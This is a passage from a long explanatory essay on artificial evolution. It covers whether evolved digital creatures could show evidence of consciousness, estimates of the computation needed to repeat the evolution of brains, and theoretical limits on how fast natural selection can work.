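The lack of shared ancestry is a more serious problem. We infer that other mammals feel pain from their behaviour and from nerves and brain regions similar to ours. Even flies, like us, sleep, can attend to one object at a time, and stop responding under anaesthetics, and their brain rhythms change when they do these things. Researchers can therefore compare flies with people, who can report what they experience. They can't make this comparison with burrowers. Experimenters could switch off part of a burrower's brain, but they would have no independent way of knowing whether they had switched off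 its experiences or only its reactions.

Burrowers also wouldn't share a language with us. Researchers could translate some of their signals by noting when burrowers use them, and could work out that one call means "food" and another "danger". A call that burrowers make when damaged is harder to translate, because it could mean "my leg is damaged" or "my leg hurts", and both would usually be true at the same time. If a burrower sometimes made the call with an undamaged leg and sometimes didn't make it with a damaged one, that would be some evidence that the call means "my leg hurts", but the burrower might just have a faulty damage sensor.

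### Would it be evidence if burrowers wondered about their own experience?

The lack of human data makes a more ambitious test possible. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed isolating an AI system from human discussions of consciousness and testing whether it can grasp the idea on its own. Burrowers are isolated from the start. Suppose that over many generations their signals develop into a language, and some of them begin to ask questions nobody taught them. They might ask whether damage feels the same to others as it does to them, or why it feels like anything when their legs would pull back anyway.

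This would be impressive evidence. The burrowers could not have picked up the questions from us, and it is hard to see how asking them would help anyone find food. The simplest explanation might be that burrowers have experiences and have noticed them. If several separately evolved populations raised the same questions, mistranslation would also be a less likely explanation.

However, the burrowers' puzzled questions have a rival explanation. A brain that has to control itself may need a simplified model of what it is doing. Such a model would leave out the brain's mechanisms, so a creature that relied on it might find its own states mysterious and say so, whether or not it experienced them. Attention schema theory holds that a similar model of attention is the basis of consciousness. Researchers could look for such a model in the burrowers' brains and trace the questions back to it. But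 finding it would not show that the burrowers were unconscious, because human puzzlement may well have the same source.

How strongly the puzzlement counts as evidence of consciousness therefore depends on the theory. A functionalist would say it shows that burrowers resemble us in a way that is probably relevant. A supporter of IIT would give it almost no weight, since *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) allows that computers could perform any function that conscious humans perform without having experiences like ours. Seth would probably say that it shows intelligence. Someone unsure which theory is right should still become noticeably more confident that burrowers are conscious, because the result is more likely if they are than if they aren't.

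If the burrowers never asked such questions, we would learn very little about whether they were conscious. To ask them, a creature needs a language that can describe more than food and danger, the ability to think about its own mind, and enough spare time. An evolving population might have experiences for millions of generations before it had any of these, and selection might never favour them. Crows and newborn babies don't puzzle over consciousness, and most people who have ever been in pain probably never wondered why pain feels like anything.

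## How much computation would repeating evolution take?

Nothing like the burrower has ever evolved in a computer, and one possible reason is that the runs have been far too small. Shulman and Bostrom made one well-known estimate of the computation needed to repeat the evolution of animal brains, and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made another. Both estimates count only the arithmetic for simulating nervous systems.

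### Counting neurons

Testing the organisms is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation. Shulman and Bostrom reason that testing a brain means letting it develop, learn and act, so they count the neurons that would need to be simulated. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is generous, because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. They then multiply by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add very little to the total, since there were fewer than 10 million people before agriculture, with under 10^18 neurons altogether.

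The simulation has to cover a billion years, somewhat longer than nervous systems have existed, in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than real time. Every second, it has to simulate 10^9 seconds of activity in each of 10^25 neurons. The computing power this requires depends on how much detail each neuron needs.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOPS) | Total operations (FLOP) |
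|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3×10^41 to 3×10^42 |
| Very simple model of one neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3×10^44 |
| Electrically realistic model | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4×10^47 |
| Detailed model of the neuron's separate parts | About 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3×10^50 to 3×10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, but only the top of that range matches their inputs. Their lowest estimate for simulating a neuron is 1 FLOPS, so simulating 10^25 neurons at 10^9 times real speed would take at least 10^34 FLOPS. A total of 10^31 would require 0.001 FLOPS per neuron, or about one operation every 17 minutes. They may have counted the reduction from using abstract neuron models twice.

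The correction strengthens their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computer power, would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that pace leads to about 10^31 FLOPS, which roughly meets the lowest figure they printed but is a thousand times less than the corrected figure of 10^34.

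The one-year deadline is arbitrary. A ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed but the same number of operations, so the totals in the last column are easier to compare with other estimates.

### Counting worms

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. The computation performed by evolution was one of six reference points she considered. She multiplied three numbers:

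- 10^21 animals alive at any time, based on estimates of 10^20 to 10^22 for nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms
- 10^4 FLOPS for each animal's brain, since the best-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons
- 10^16 seconds, or very roughly the 600 million years since the first neurons

Cotra estimates that repeating evolution would take 10^41 FLOP. She bases this on nematodes because tiny animals have probably always been numerous. The seven billion people in her calculation, with brains that each perform 10^15 FLOPS, do about as much computation as all the nematodes, but there were very few people for nearly all of evolutionary history.

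Cotra's figure is within a factor of three of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected minimum, and the difference comes from their longer timespan. The agreement is partly luck, because Cotra assumes fewer neurons than they do, about 300 per worm, but allows about 30 FLOPS for each one. With the most detailed neurons in the table, her total would rise to about 3×10^49. She also says that she did not investigate her inputs very thoroughly. The largest uncertainty in both estimates is the biological question of how much of a neuron's activity matters.

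### How far away is 10^41?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The world's total AI computing capacity was about 15 million H100 equivalents in January, according to Epoch AI data reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. The capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If total capacity has grown at the same rate since January, it stood at around 35 million H100 equivalents in late 2026, enough for about 10^30 operations a year.

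| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5×10^26 |
| A data centre with 700,000 H100 equivalents, running for a year | 2×10^28 |
| All the world's AI chips in late 2026, running for a year | 10^30 |
| Cotra's evolution estimate | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's range, recalculated | 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 |

The data centre in the table is the size of Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle. All the AI chips in the world would need about 100 billion years, or seven times the age of the universe, to perform 10^41 operations. No single organisation has all of these chips, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

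Continued growth would greatly shorten the wait. Computation in the largest language-model training runs has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a single run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years. But part of that growth comes from spending more money and using more electricity, and neither can keep increasing that fast for long. The chips in the January total needed over 10 gigawatts. At the same efficiency, 10^41 operations would use as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in about 12,000 years. Computers would have to become thousands of times more efficient before anyone could consider repeating evolution on this scale.

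### What the estimates leave out

*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) objects that the environment would have to be simulated as well as the neurons. The extra computation matters most for animals with small brains. If simulating a worm's body, the soil around it and its neighbours took a million FLOPS, Cotra's total would rise to 10^43, and about 99% of it would come from simulating things other than neurons. The same surroundings would add almost nothing to the computation needed to simulate a human brain. Cotra generally expects environments to need much less computation than the agents in them, which is more plausible for people than for worms.

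Nobody knows how realistic the environment has to be. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating nature in full physical detail would be completely infeasible, but they doubt that this is necessary. They think a world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and they point out that AI programs already develop in very simple worlds, such as games. That may be right for intelligence, but it is less reassuring for consciousness, because a population that evolved on abstract puzzles might never need hunger, fear or pain. Robots could evolve in the real world instead of a simulation, but only in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that important stages of evolution might then take millions of years.

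Both estimates also begin after the evolution of cells. *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 5×10^30 living cells on Earth today. Even if each cell took only one operation per second to simulate, simulating that many for 4 billion years would take about 6×10^47 FLOP, or six million times Cotra's figure. Starting with ready-made neurons avoids this computation, but then the run no longer shows that a mind can evolve from a bare self-replicator. Cotra accepts that her figure may be too low because it ignores the forerunners of neurons and the work done by DNA in very simple animals.

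The largest omission from both totals could be failed runs. Each total covers one planet's history, and if that history included a hard step, most repeats would fail. If one run in 1,000 succeeded, a designer would need 1,000 runs on average, which would raise the 10^41 total to 10^44. If one in 10^15 succeeded, the total would be 10^56, and the evidence from Earth's history doesn't rule out odds that long.

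Both estimates cover evolution all the way to humans, but conscious animals may have appeared much earlier. If Ginsburg and Jablonka are right that open-ended learning dates from the Cambrian, which began about 540 million years ago, then consciousness arrived early in Cotra's 600 million years. A run that stopped there might take only a tenth of the computation, which would reduce the shortfall from eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to ten.

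### How much could a designer save?

Natural selection was a very wasteful way to produce intelligence, since it was not directed at that goal. Shulman and Bostrom give several examples. Much of the selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that are always lethal keep arising. Many animals die too young to benefit from learning, and larger brains use energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them.

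A designer could select for a single ability and test it with less computation. For example, ten minutes might be enough to test how well a worm learns, even if it lives for three days. Simulating only those ten minutes would cut the computation per test by a factor of about 400, provided that the short test picked out the same worms as a full life would. Smaller populations might save far more computation. Cotra mentions them as one fairly simple way to improve on nature, along with measuring fitness less noisily. But designers can't count the saving from skipping metabolism a second time, because both estimates already start with nervous systems.

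Shulman and Bostrom find no good basis for adding up such savings. They say the total could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and the choice of figure makes an enormous difference.

| Saving | Time on all AI chips of late 2026, starting from 10^41 FLOP | The same, starting from 3×10^51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 billion years | 3×10^21 years |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 1 million years | 3×10^16 years |
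| 10 orders of magnitude | 10 years | 300 billion years |
| 25 orders of magnitude | Less than a millionth of a second | About 2.5 hours |

In the most optimistic case, a single H100 could repeat the evolution of human intelligence in ten seconds. Researchers routinely use more computation than that in one artificial evolution experiment, and no such experiment has produced a mind. So either the starting figure is higher than 10^41 or nobody has yet found savings that large. The other cases are harder to dismiss. A very large organisation could run the project if it cut the lower figure by 10 to 12 orders of magnitude, but we don't know whether savings of that size are possible.

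### What digital evolution achieves today

Digital organisms have always reproduced quickly, but in small populations. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (Moreno, Yang et al., 2024) compares Avida on a single processor with one flask of Lenski's bacteria. Avida runs about 20,000 generations a day and the bacteria go through six or seven, but the flask has an effective population of 30 million, while Avida has 10,000 organisms. Both produce about 200 million births a day.

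Newer hardware removes much of this limit on population size. The Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine is a single chip the size of a dinner plate, with more than 800,000 small processors in a grid. Each processor has its own memory and exchanges messages with its neighbours. In these experiments, every processor holds a small population and occasionally sends organisms to the processors next to it. The experiments lasted minutes, so the chip's daily figures are extrapolations.

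| | Organisms | Generations a day | Births a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flask of Lenski's bacteria | 30 million | 6 to 7 | 2×10^8 |
| Avida on one processor | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2×10^8 |
| Wafer-scale chip, 2024 | 18 million | 1.5 billion | 3×10^16 |
| Wafer-scale chip, 2025 | 191 million | 300 million | 6×10^16 |
| Wafer-scale chip, 2026 | 226 million | 760 million | 1.7×10^17 |

*A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 954 trillion births in 24 minutes. In the 2026 experiment, Moreno and colleagues ran 5 million generations in about ten minutes, with a birth rate nearly a billion times Avida's. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. The chip would need about 16 billion years to simulate even the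 lower number.

The organisms are also far simpler than Avida's. In the experiment by Singhvi and colleagues, a genome was a single number that stood for the organism's fitness, plus some markers for tracing its ancestry. Mutations raised or lowered the number slightly. To choose a parent, the program picked two organisms and took the one with the higher number 10% of the time, and otherwise chose at random. These organisms can't do anything, so they can't become more intelligent. The researchers were testing ways to reconstruct family trees on a chip with too little memory to record every birth, which didn't require complex organisms.

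Giving the organisms brains would use up most of the gains. Each processor has 48 kilobytes of memory, so if a worm's brain took one byte for each of its 7,500 connections, a processor could hold about six brains, and the whole chip about 5 million. Running a brain at Cotra's 10^4 FLOPS for a three-day life would also take about 2.6 billion operations, whereas comparing two numbers takes a handful. This is why births per day can be a misleading measure of progress, and why worlds whose creatures have neural networks, such as JaxLife, have had hundreds of inhabitants instead of hundreds of millions.

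Moreno and colleagues hope that artificial life will resemble deep learning, where much larger systems gained abilities that small ones lacked. The wafer-scale experiments show that very large populations are now practical. Testing whether larger populations produce new abilities will require organisms capable of evolving them.

### Why trained AI doesn't test the estimate

AI systems trained on human data can already solve many kinds of problem, and the largest known training run used about 200 trillion times less computation than Cotra's evolution estimate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reports that her overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. These findings do not necessarily mean that her evolution estimate was far too high.

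Cotra's forecast combined several hypotheses about how people would build intelligent machines, and repeating evolution required the most computation. Another hypothesis started from the computation that one human brain performs by the age of 32, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra doubted that evolution was the best guide and thought it very likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. Rapid progress in AI is therefore evidence that engineers don't need to repeat evolution to build intelligent machines, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much computation a repeat would take.

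Training on human data starts from much of what evolution and human culture have already produced. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from 300 billion words and pieces of words, nearly all written by people, whose brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Learning to reason from such text takes less work than discovering reasoning from scratch.

The method of learning is different too. During training, the computer calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would reduce the error, then changes all of them together. Each life provides much less information to natural selection, because only the number of offspring counts. Engineers also choose the network's design, whereas Cotra's estimate assumes a starting point as primitive as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells.

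Trained AI therefore supports the engineering version of Shulman and Bostrom's argument but not the version that relies on genetic algorithms. To test the estimate, researchers would need to evolve a population capable of general problem solving in a simulated world, starting from simple nervous systems and using no human data. The computation this took would be the first measurement to compare with 10^41.

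## What limits the speed of evolution by natural selection?

Faster hardware runs more generations per day, but it doesn't reduce the number needed. At 760 million generations a day, the pace of the 2026 wafer-scale experiment, a run of a billion generations would take about 32 hours. Lenski's bacteria would need about 400,000 years. But if evolving a mind took 10^30 generations, even the chip would need more than 10^18 years. Biologists and computer scientists have proposed several limits on what a population can achieve per generation. Some depend on facts about animals that don't apply to digital organisms, while others come from the problem evolution has to solve.

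### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for natural selection to replace one version of a gene with another (reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers*, Haldane, 1990). He considered a change in the environment, such as pollution or a new predator, that makes a rare version A better than the common version a.

In the simplest case, each organism carries one copy of the gene. For every carrier of A that survives, only 1 − k carriers of a do. If a share q of the population carries a, then a share kq dies in each generation for lack of A. Meanwhile q falls by about kq(1 − q) per generation. Adding up the deaths until a has gone gives a total, as a multiple of the population size, of

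D = ∫ kq dt = ∫ dq/(1 − q) = −ln p₀

where p₀ is the share that carried A at the start. The strength of selection, k, cancels out.

Suppose 100 organisms in a population of a million carry A, so p₀ is 1 in 10,000 and D is 9.2. About 9.2 million organisms must die because they lack A, which is about nine times the population. If k is 1%, A takes about 1,800 generations to spread from 100 organisms to all but 100. If k is 10%, it takes about 180 generations, but the total number of deaths is nearly the same.

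Animals carry two copies of most genes, which can hide a gene variant from selection and increase the number of deaths needed for one variant to replace another. Haldane estimated that D, the total of these deaths divided by the population size, usually lies between 10 and 100, and he took 30 as typical. If a species replaces one gene every n generations, its average fitness is then about e^(−30/n) of the best possible. The species loses about 10% of its fitness when n is 300, but 98% when n is 7.5, which Haldane thought hardly compatible with survival. He suggested 300 generations per replacement as a realistic average, so two species that differ in 1,000 genes would need at least 300,000 generations to diverge.

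He doubted that selecting several genes at once would help. Among 10^12 bacteria, one might carry three useful variants that each occur in 1 in 10,000. Its descendants could take over more quickly than if the three variants spread one after another, but the total number of deaths would be the same, because −ln(10^−12) is 27.6, three times the 9.2 for a single variant.

Haldane expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision", and later biologists found several weaknesses in them. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, report William Feller's objection that selection may require far fewer deaths than Haldane calculated, because he neglected changes in population size. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* restricts the limit to cases where organisms die for falling below a fixed standard, regardless of how many competitors they have.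 An oak drops thousands of acorns, and nearly all of them die whatever their genes. If genes only influence which acorns fill the few vacant places, selection adds no deaths. One death can also remove many inferior genes if the organisms that carry the most of them are the ones that die.

TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121* answers an argument that humans and apes had too little time to diverge. It adds that most of the genetic differences between them probably spread by chance or alongside selected genes. This is a good answer to the argument, but it doesn't make adaptation faster.

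Haldane's limit matters little for digital organisms because it depends on parents having few offspring to spare, and a designer can let each parent have a thousand. If only one offspring in a thousand survives, a variant can become up to a thousand times as common in one generation, so one that starts at 1 in 10,000 could take over in two generations. The offspring that die still use processor time, but their deaths don't threaten the population with extinction.

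### How many bits can a genome gain?

Haldane's cost can also be expressed as information. A genome gains one bit when selection settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers would have been equally likely by chance. A site in DNA has four possible letters, so settling it is worth two bits. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts the geneticist Motoo Kimura's observation that Haldane's cost equals the information gained by fixing a variant. For a variant that starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, that is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

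Suppose every organism in an asexual population has two offspring, and half of all offspring die. A genome can then at most double its share of the population in each generation, which suggests a speed limit of one bit per generation. For example, about one random genome in a million contains a particular sequence of 20 binary digits, so that sequence needs about 20 doublings to take over, and the population gains 20 bits in 20 generations. Harsher selection raises the limit only slowly. If one offspring in a thousand survives instead of one in two, the limit rises from one bit to about ten.

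The physicist David MacKay showed that recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, lets a population evolve much faster. His model resembles the toy example of eight-digit strings, except that genomes have G digits. Fitness is the number of 1s, each generation produces twice as many offspring as there is room for, and the fitter half survive. A random genome has half its digits right. MacKay counts this as zero information and a perfect genome as G bits, so each extra correct digit adds about two bits.

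Without recombination, new variation comes only from mutation. Suppose three quarters of the digits are already correct and each offspring has u mutations on average. Selection can use the differences these mutations create between offspring to raise the average number of correct digits by about √u. But three mutations in four spoil a correct digit and only one corrects a wrong digit, so mutation lowers the average by u/2. The net gain, √u − u/2, is greatest at one mutation per offspring, where it is half a digit, or one bit. At four mutations per offspring, the gain is zero.

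With recombination, the number of correct digits varies between genomes by something like √G/2, because each digit varies almost independently. The fitter half therefore beat the average by an amount proportional to √G. An asexual population can make a gain like this at the start, but soon nearly everyone descends from a few winners and the variation is gone. Recombination restores it by shuffling the digits into new combinations. For a genome of a million digits, MacKay's model gives these figures:

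| | Without recombination | With recombination |
|---|---|---|
| Bits gained per generation when 75% of digits are right | 1 | 540 |
| Generations to get from 50% right to 75% | 250,000 | 840 |
| Generations to get from 50% right to 90% | 640,000 | 1,500 |

The population must be large enough to keep useful digits from disappearing by chance. In a genome of G digits, selection on any single digit is weak, roughly 1/√G, so a genome of a million digits needs a population well above a thousand. Populations of that size are easy to arrange in a computer, and so is mating. Andrews and Salzberg's *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* generalises MacKay's models to compare genetic algorithms with simple hill-climbing.

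It is harder for a designer to satisfy the assumption that each digit contributes separately. An instruction in a program often works only with the instructions around it, so mixing two good programs can produce a broken one. The gain from recombination therefore depends on an encoding that lets parts from different parents work together.

MacKay's result contradicted Robert Worden's 1995 argument that even sexual populations typically gain only a small fraction of a bit per generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, applied a limit of one bit per generation to mammals, but later added that simulations did not match it. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accepts the square-root result and suggests that Worden may have made other assumptions that rule it out. Worden defended his limit in a postscript, *A Speed Limit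 for Evolution* (Worden, 2022).

### The cost of gaining information and keeping it

Much of this disagreement is about how strong selection is and how many sites it acts on. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be under mutation and chance alone. A population of N organisms can gain at most kNC bits per generation. Here k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally organisms reproduce:

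C = Σ x w log₂ w

where x is the share of the population with a given genome and w is that genome's number of offspring relative to the average. If half the organisms have 10% more offspring than average and half have 10% fewer, C is 0.0072. An asexual population of 100 can then gain at most 0.72 bits per generation, and one of 10,000 can gain at most 72.

Hledík and colleagues found that a population can gain up to N bits per unit of C when selection on each site is weak, but as little as one bit when it is strong. In the extreme case, only the carriers of a new mutation reproduce, and the mutation takes over in one generation. Most of C then comes from forcing the population along an unlikely path, when weaker selection might have led to the same result. Worden and Kimura missed the greater efficiency of weak selection because they derived their stricter limits from models without chance.

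Some of a population's selection also has to go toward keeping what it has gained, because mutations keep damaging it. In a model with 100 organisms and a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000 per site, strong selection maintains about 6,900 bits per unit of C, and weak selection maintains up to about 960,000. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 sites each, where each good variant raised fitness by only 1%. The population maintained 88 bits of information about the trait with a C of 0.0012 per generation, even though every site was close to random.

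Digital evolution can avoid much of the burden of keeping information, since a computer can store a genome indefinitely without errors. A designer is limited more by the number of organisms tested. The limit of kNC bits per generation amounts to kC bits per organism, which is two bits if half the offspring die and the survivors mate. Harsher selection raises this figure at first, but Hledík and colleagues note that it eventually slows long-term progress by removing the diversity that later selection needs.

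### Why more mutation stops helping

Mutation supplies improvements, but it also damages genomes that already work. If offspring have an average of U mutations each, a share e^(−U) has none. The share with one particular improvement and no other change is proportional to U × e^(−U), which is greatest when U is 1.

| Average mutations per offspring | Offspring copied perfectly | Supply of undamaged improvements, compared with the maximum | Perfect copies per parent with the best genome |
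|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 25% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 82% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 14% | 74% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9% | 0.03 |

The best genome disappears once it leaves fewer than one perfect copy for every offspring its rivals leave. In this example, that happens at ln 4, or about 1.4, mutations per offspring. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this error threshold in 1971. The threshold also limits genome size. At one error per 1,000 digits, a genome can maintain about 1,400 digits that matter, and cutting the error rate tenfold allows ten times as many.

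The threshold is sharp here because every mutant is equally bad. On a smoother landscape, quality declines gradually as the mutation rate rises, and digits with no effect on fitness don't count towards the limit. Recombination can also help a population get rid of harmful mutations.

A designer who scores organisms can remove the threshold by copying the best genome unchanged into each new generation, as Thompson did with his circuits. Without a fitness function to identify the best genome, the designer can still lower the error rate. Either way, too little mutation leaves selection with too little variation to act on. Letting organisms evolve their own mutation rates does not reliably solve this. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* found that on rugged landscapes the rates typically fall too low for the best long-term progress.

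### Why larger populations give diminishing returns

A larger population produces more useful mutations, but in an asexual population these mutations compete with one another, which biologists call clonal interference. If one organism acquires better vision and another acquires better memory, no descendant can inherit both mutations. One lineage has to evolve the other's improvement independently or be outcompeted.

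Suppose one birth in a million brings a mutation that raises fitness by 5%. About 10% of these mutations survive the first few generations, when they are rare enough to disappear by chance.

| Population | Generations between mutations that survive | Generations for one to spread through the population |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 370 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 460 |
| 1 million | 10 | 550 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 740 |

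In the population of 10,000, one mutation usually finishes spreading before the next appears, so evolution speeds up almost in proportion to population size. In the population of a million, about 55 more mutations start to spread while one is spreading, and most of them are lost. Above that size, speed grows roughly with the logarithm of population size, so a population of 100 million might evolve only about twice as fast as one of a million.

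A useful mutation may take a long time to appear in a small population. Nunney, who revisited Haldane's limit in 2003, recommends linking small populations of endangered animals, because the combined population could adapt when its isolated parts could not.

Clonal interference also limits how much information a population can maintain. Hledík and colleagues cite a proof by Chris Watkins that an asexual population can't keep more than about ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate per site. At a mutation rate of 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 14,000 bits for a million organisms and 21,000 for a billion.

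Recombination reduces interference between good variants because it can bring better vision and better memory together in one descendant. Some interference remains, because very strong selection still eliminates good variants that occur in poor genomes. Recombination can also break up combinations of genes that work only together. So for digital organisms, the way the genome is encoded again matters as much as the size of the population.

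### Searches without a slope

If information were the only limit, artificial evolution could be fast. A human genome can hold at most six billion bits, and probably far fewer of them matter. At one bit per generation, a population evolving at the wafer-scale chip's pace could gain six billion bits in eight days. This assumes that there is always an improvement for selection to favour, but finding one can take far longer than spreading it through the population.

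*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) examines how the time needed to evolve a new function depends on the length L of the gene that encodes it. If the time grows polynomially, for instance as L², doubling the length quadruples the time. If it grows exponentially, each added letter multiplies the time, and long genes soon become impossible to find.

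In Chatterjee and colleagues' basic model, a gene works if it resembles an ideal sequence closely enough. All other sequences are equally useless, so the population wanders among them by chance. With four possible letters, a random sequence differs from the ideal in about three quarters of its positions. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the wait grows polynomially with sequence length if the gene still works with at least that many differences, and exponentially if it works only with a smaller share.

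Even a function that tolerates many wrong letters can therefore be too rare to find. If up to half the letters can be wrong, about one random sequence in 15 million works for a gene of 100 letters. For a gene of 1,000 letters, a typical length in bacteria, only about one in 10^64 works. A line of bacteria dividing every 20 minutes since life began would have gone through only about 10^14 generations.

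The average wait is long even when a sequence starts near its target. If a sequence of 1,000 letters differs from the ideal in 510 places and needs to get down to 500, the next mutation is almost three times as likely to increase the number of differences as to reduce it. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that running many searches in parallel doesn't help unless the number of searches grows exponentially with the sequence length, L. Recombination shortens the wait by a factor of at most about L, which is far too little to offset its exponential growth. Scattering many targets at random among the possible sequences doesn't necessarily help either.

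Their solution is to restart the search repeatedly from a place close to the target. Suppose a gene of 1,000 letters is two specific mutations away from a new function. The chance that the next two mutations are the right ones is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 million. Most copies will mutate away from the target, but if evolution keeps producing fresh copies of the starting gene, a few million attempts will probably be enough. Doubling the gene's length only quadruples the number of attempts needed. In nature, gene duplication can supply these copies while the original gene keeps its function.

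The negative results hold only when no series of fitness improvements leads toward the target, or when the series stops well short of it. They apply much better to the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU than to those also rewarded for simpler operations. A designer can create such a series by rewarding intermediate steps, or can let the search restart by saving organisms and allowing mutations that duplicate whole blocks of code. Duplication is better suited to a mind whose design nobody knows, because the designer doesn't have to recognise which organisms are worth saving.

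### What success rates can teach a population

In 2009, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a theory of which behaviours a population can evolve when selection depends only on how well each organism does overall. In this theory, an organism meets many situations, and an ideal rule determines the best response to each. A class of rules is evolvable if a population can get as close as we like to any ideal rule in the class, using a number of generations, organisms and experiences that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

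Suppose food has three features, A, B and C, each present half the time and independently of the others. In one world, food is safe only if all three are present. In the other, it is safe if an odd number are present. The table shows how often an organism judges correctly if it applies the right kind of rule but considers only some of the features.

| Features considered | Safe if all three are present | Safe if an odd number are present |
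|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% |
| A | 62.5% | 50% |
| A and B | 87.5% | 50% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% |

In the first world, selection rewards every step towards the right rule. In the second, known as a parity problem, an organism that considers only two of the three features does no better than one that guesses. With 100 features there are about 10^30 possible parity rules, and every wrong rule gives the correct answer exactly half the time. Valiant proved that parity is not evolvable, no matter how the genome represents the rule, while rules of the first kind are evolvable when the features are independent and equally common.

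This limit depends on two assumptions that a designer can change. The first is that the rule is useful only when complete, so rewarding partial versions separately would make it easier to evolve. The second is that selection depends only on total scores. A learner told after each meal whether the food was safe can work out a parity rule from a few hundred examples with ordinary algebra. Organisms that learn during their lives could therefore solve problems that selection on total scores cannot. Nobody knows how much of intelligence resembles parity, but the abilities of crows and octopuses suggest that a good deal of it can evolve through useful intermediate stages.

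### Landscapes that take too long to climb

Evolution can be slow even when every step is an improvement, because there may be too many steps. Biologists have long worried that a population will get stuck on a low fitness peak, where every available mutation is harmful. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* traces this idea to Sewall Wright's work in 1932. Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) shows that on some fitness landscapes a population can't reach even a low peak in a feasible time. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares such a landscape to a mountain turned into a maze.

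The difficulty comes from interactions between genes, which can make the same mutation helpful at one time and harmful at another. A population may therefore have to change a gene back and forth many times before it reaches a fitness peak. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a way to build fitness landscapes where this happens. Adding two genes to a landscape that takes k steps to climb can produce one that takes 2(k + 1), provided that the fittest available mutant always takes over. If a two-gene landscape takes two steps, this method gives 62 steps for ten genes and about 2×10^15 for 100. In each step, a mutation spreads through the population, which may take hundreds of generations.

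Other rules for choosing the next mutant don't always help. In the NK model, a standard model of rugged landscapes, each gene's effect depends on K others. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) proves that even when K is 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. If a widely believed assumption in complexity theory holds, no evolutionary process can reach a peak in polynomial time on all such landscapes.

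These results are about worst cases, and Kaznatcheev says it is an open question how common hard landscapes are in nature. The possible length of a climb depends greatly on how the genes interact. According to work described in *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth* (Kaznatcheev, 2024), long climbs are impossible if each gene has two versions and the genes interact in pairs that form a tree, with no loops. Slightly denser networks allow exponentially long climbs, and *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) finds that interactions with a single extra gene can be enough to make them possible.

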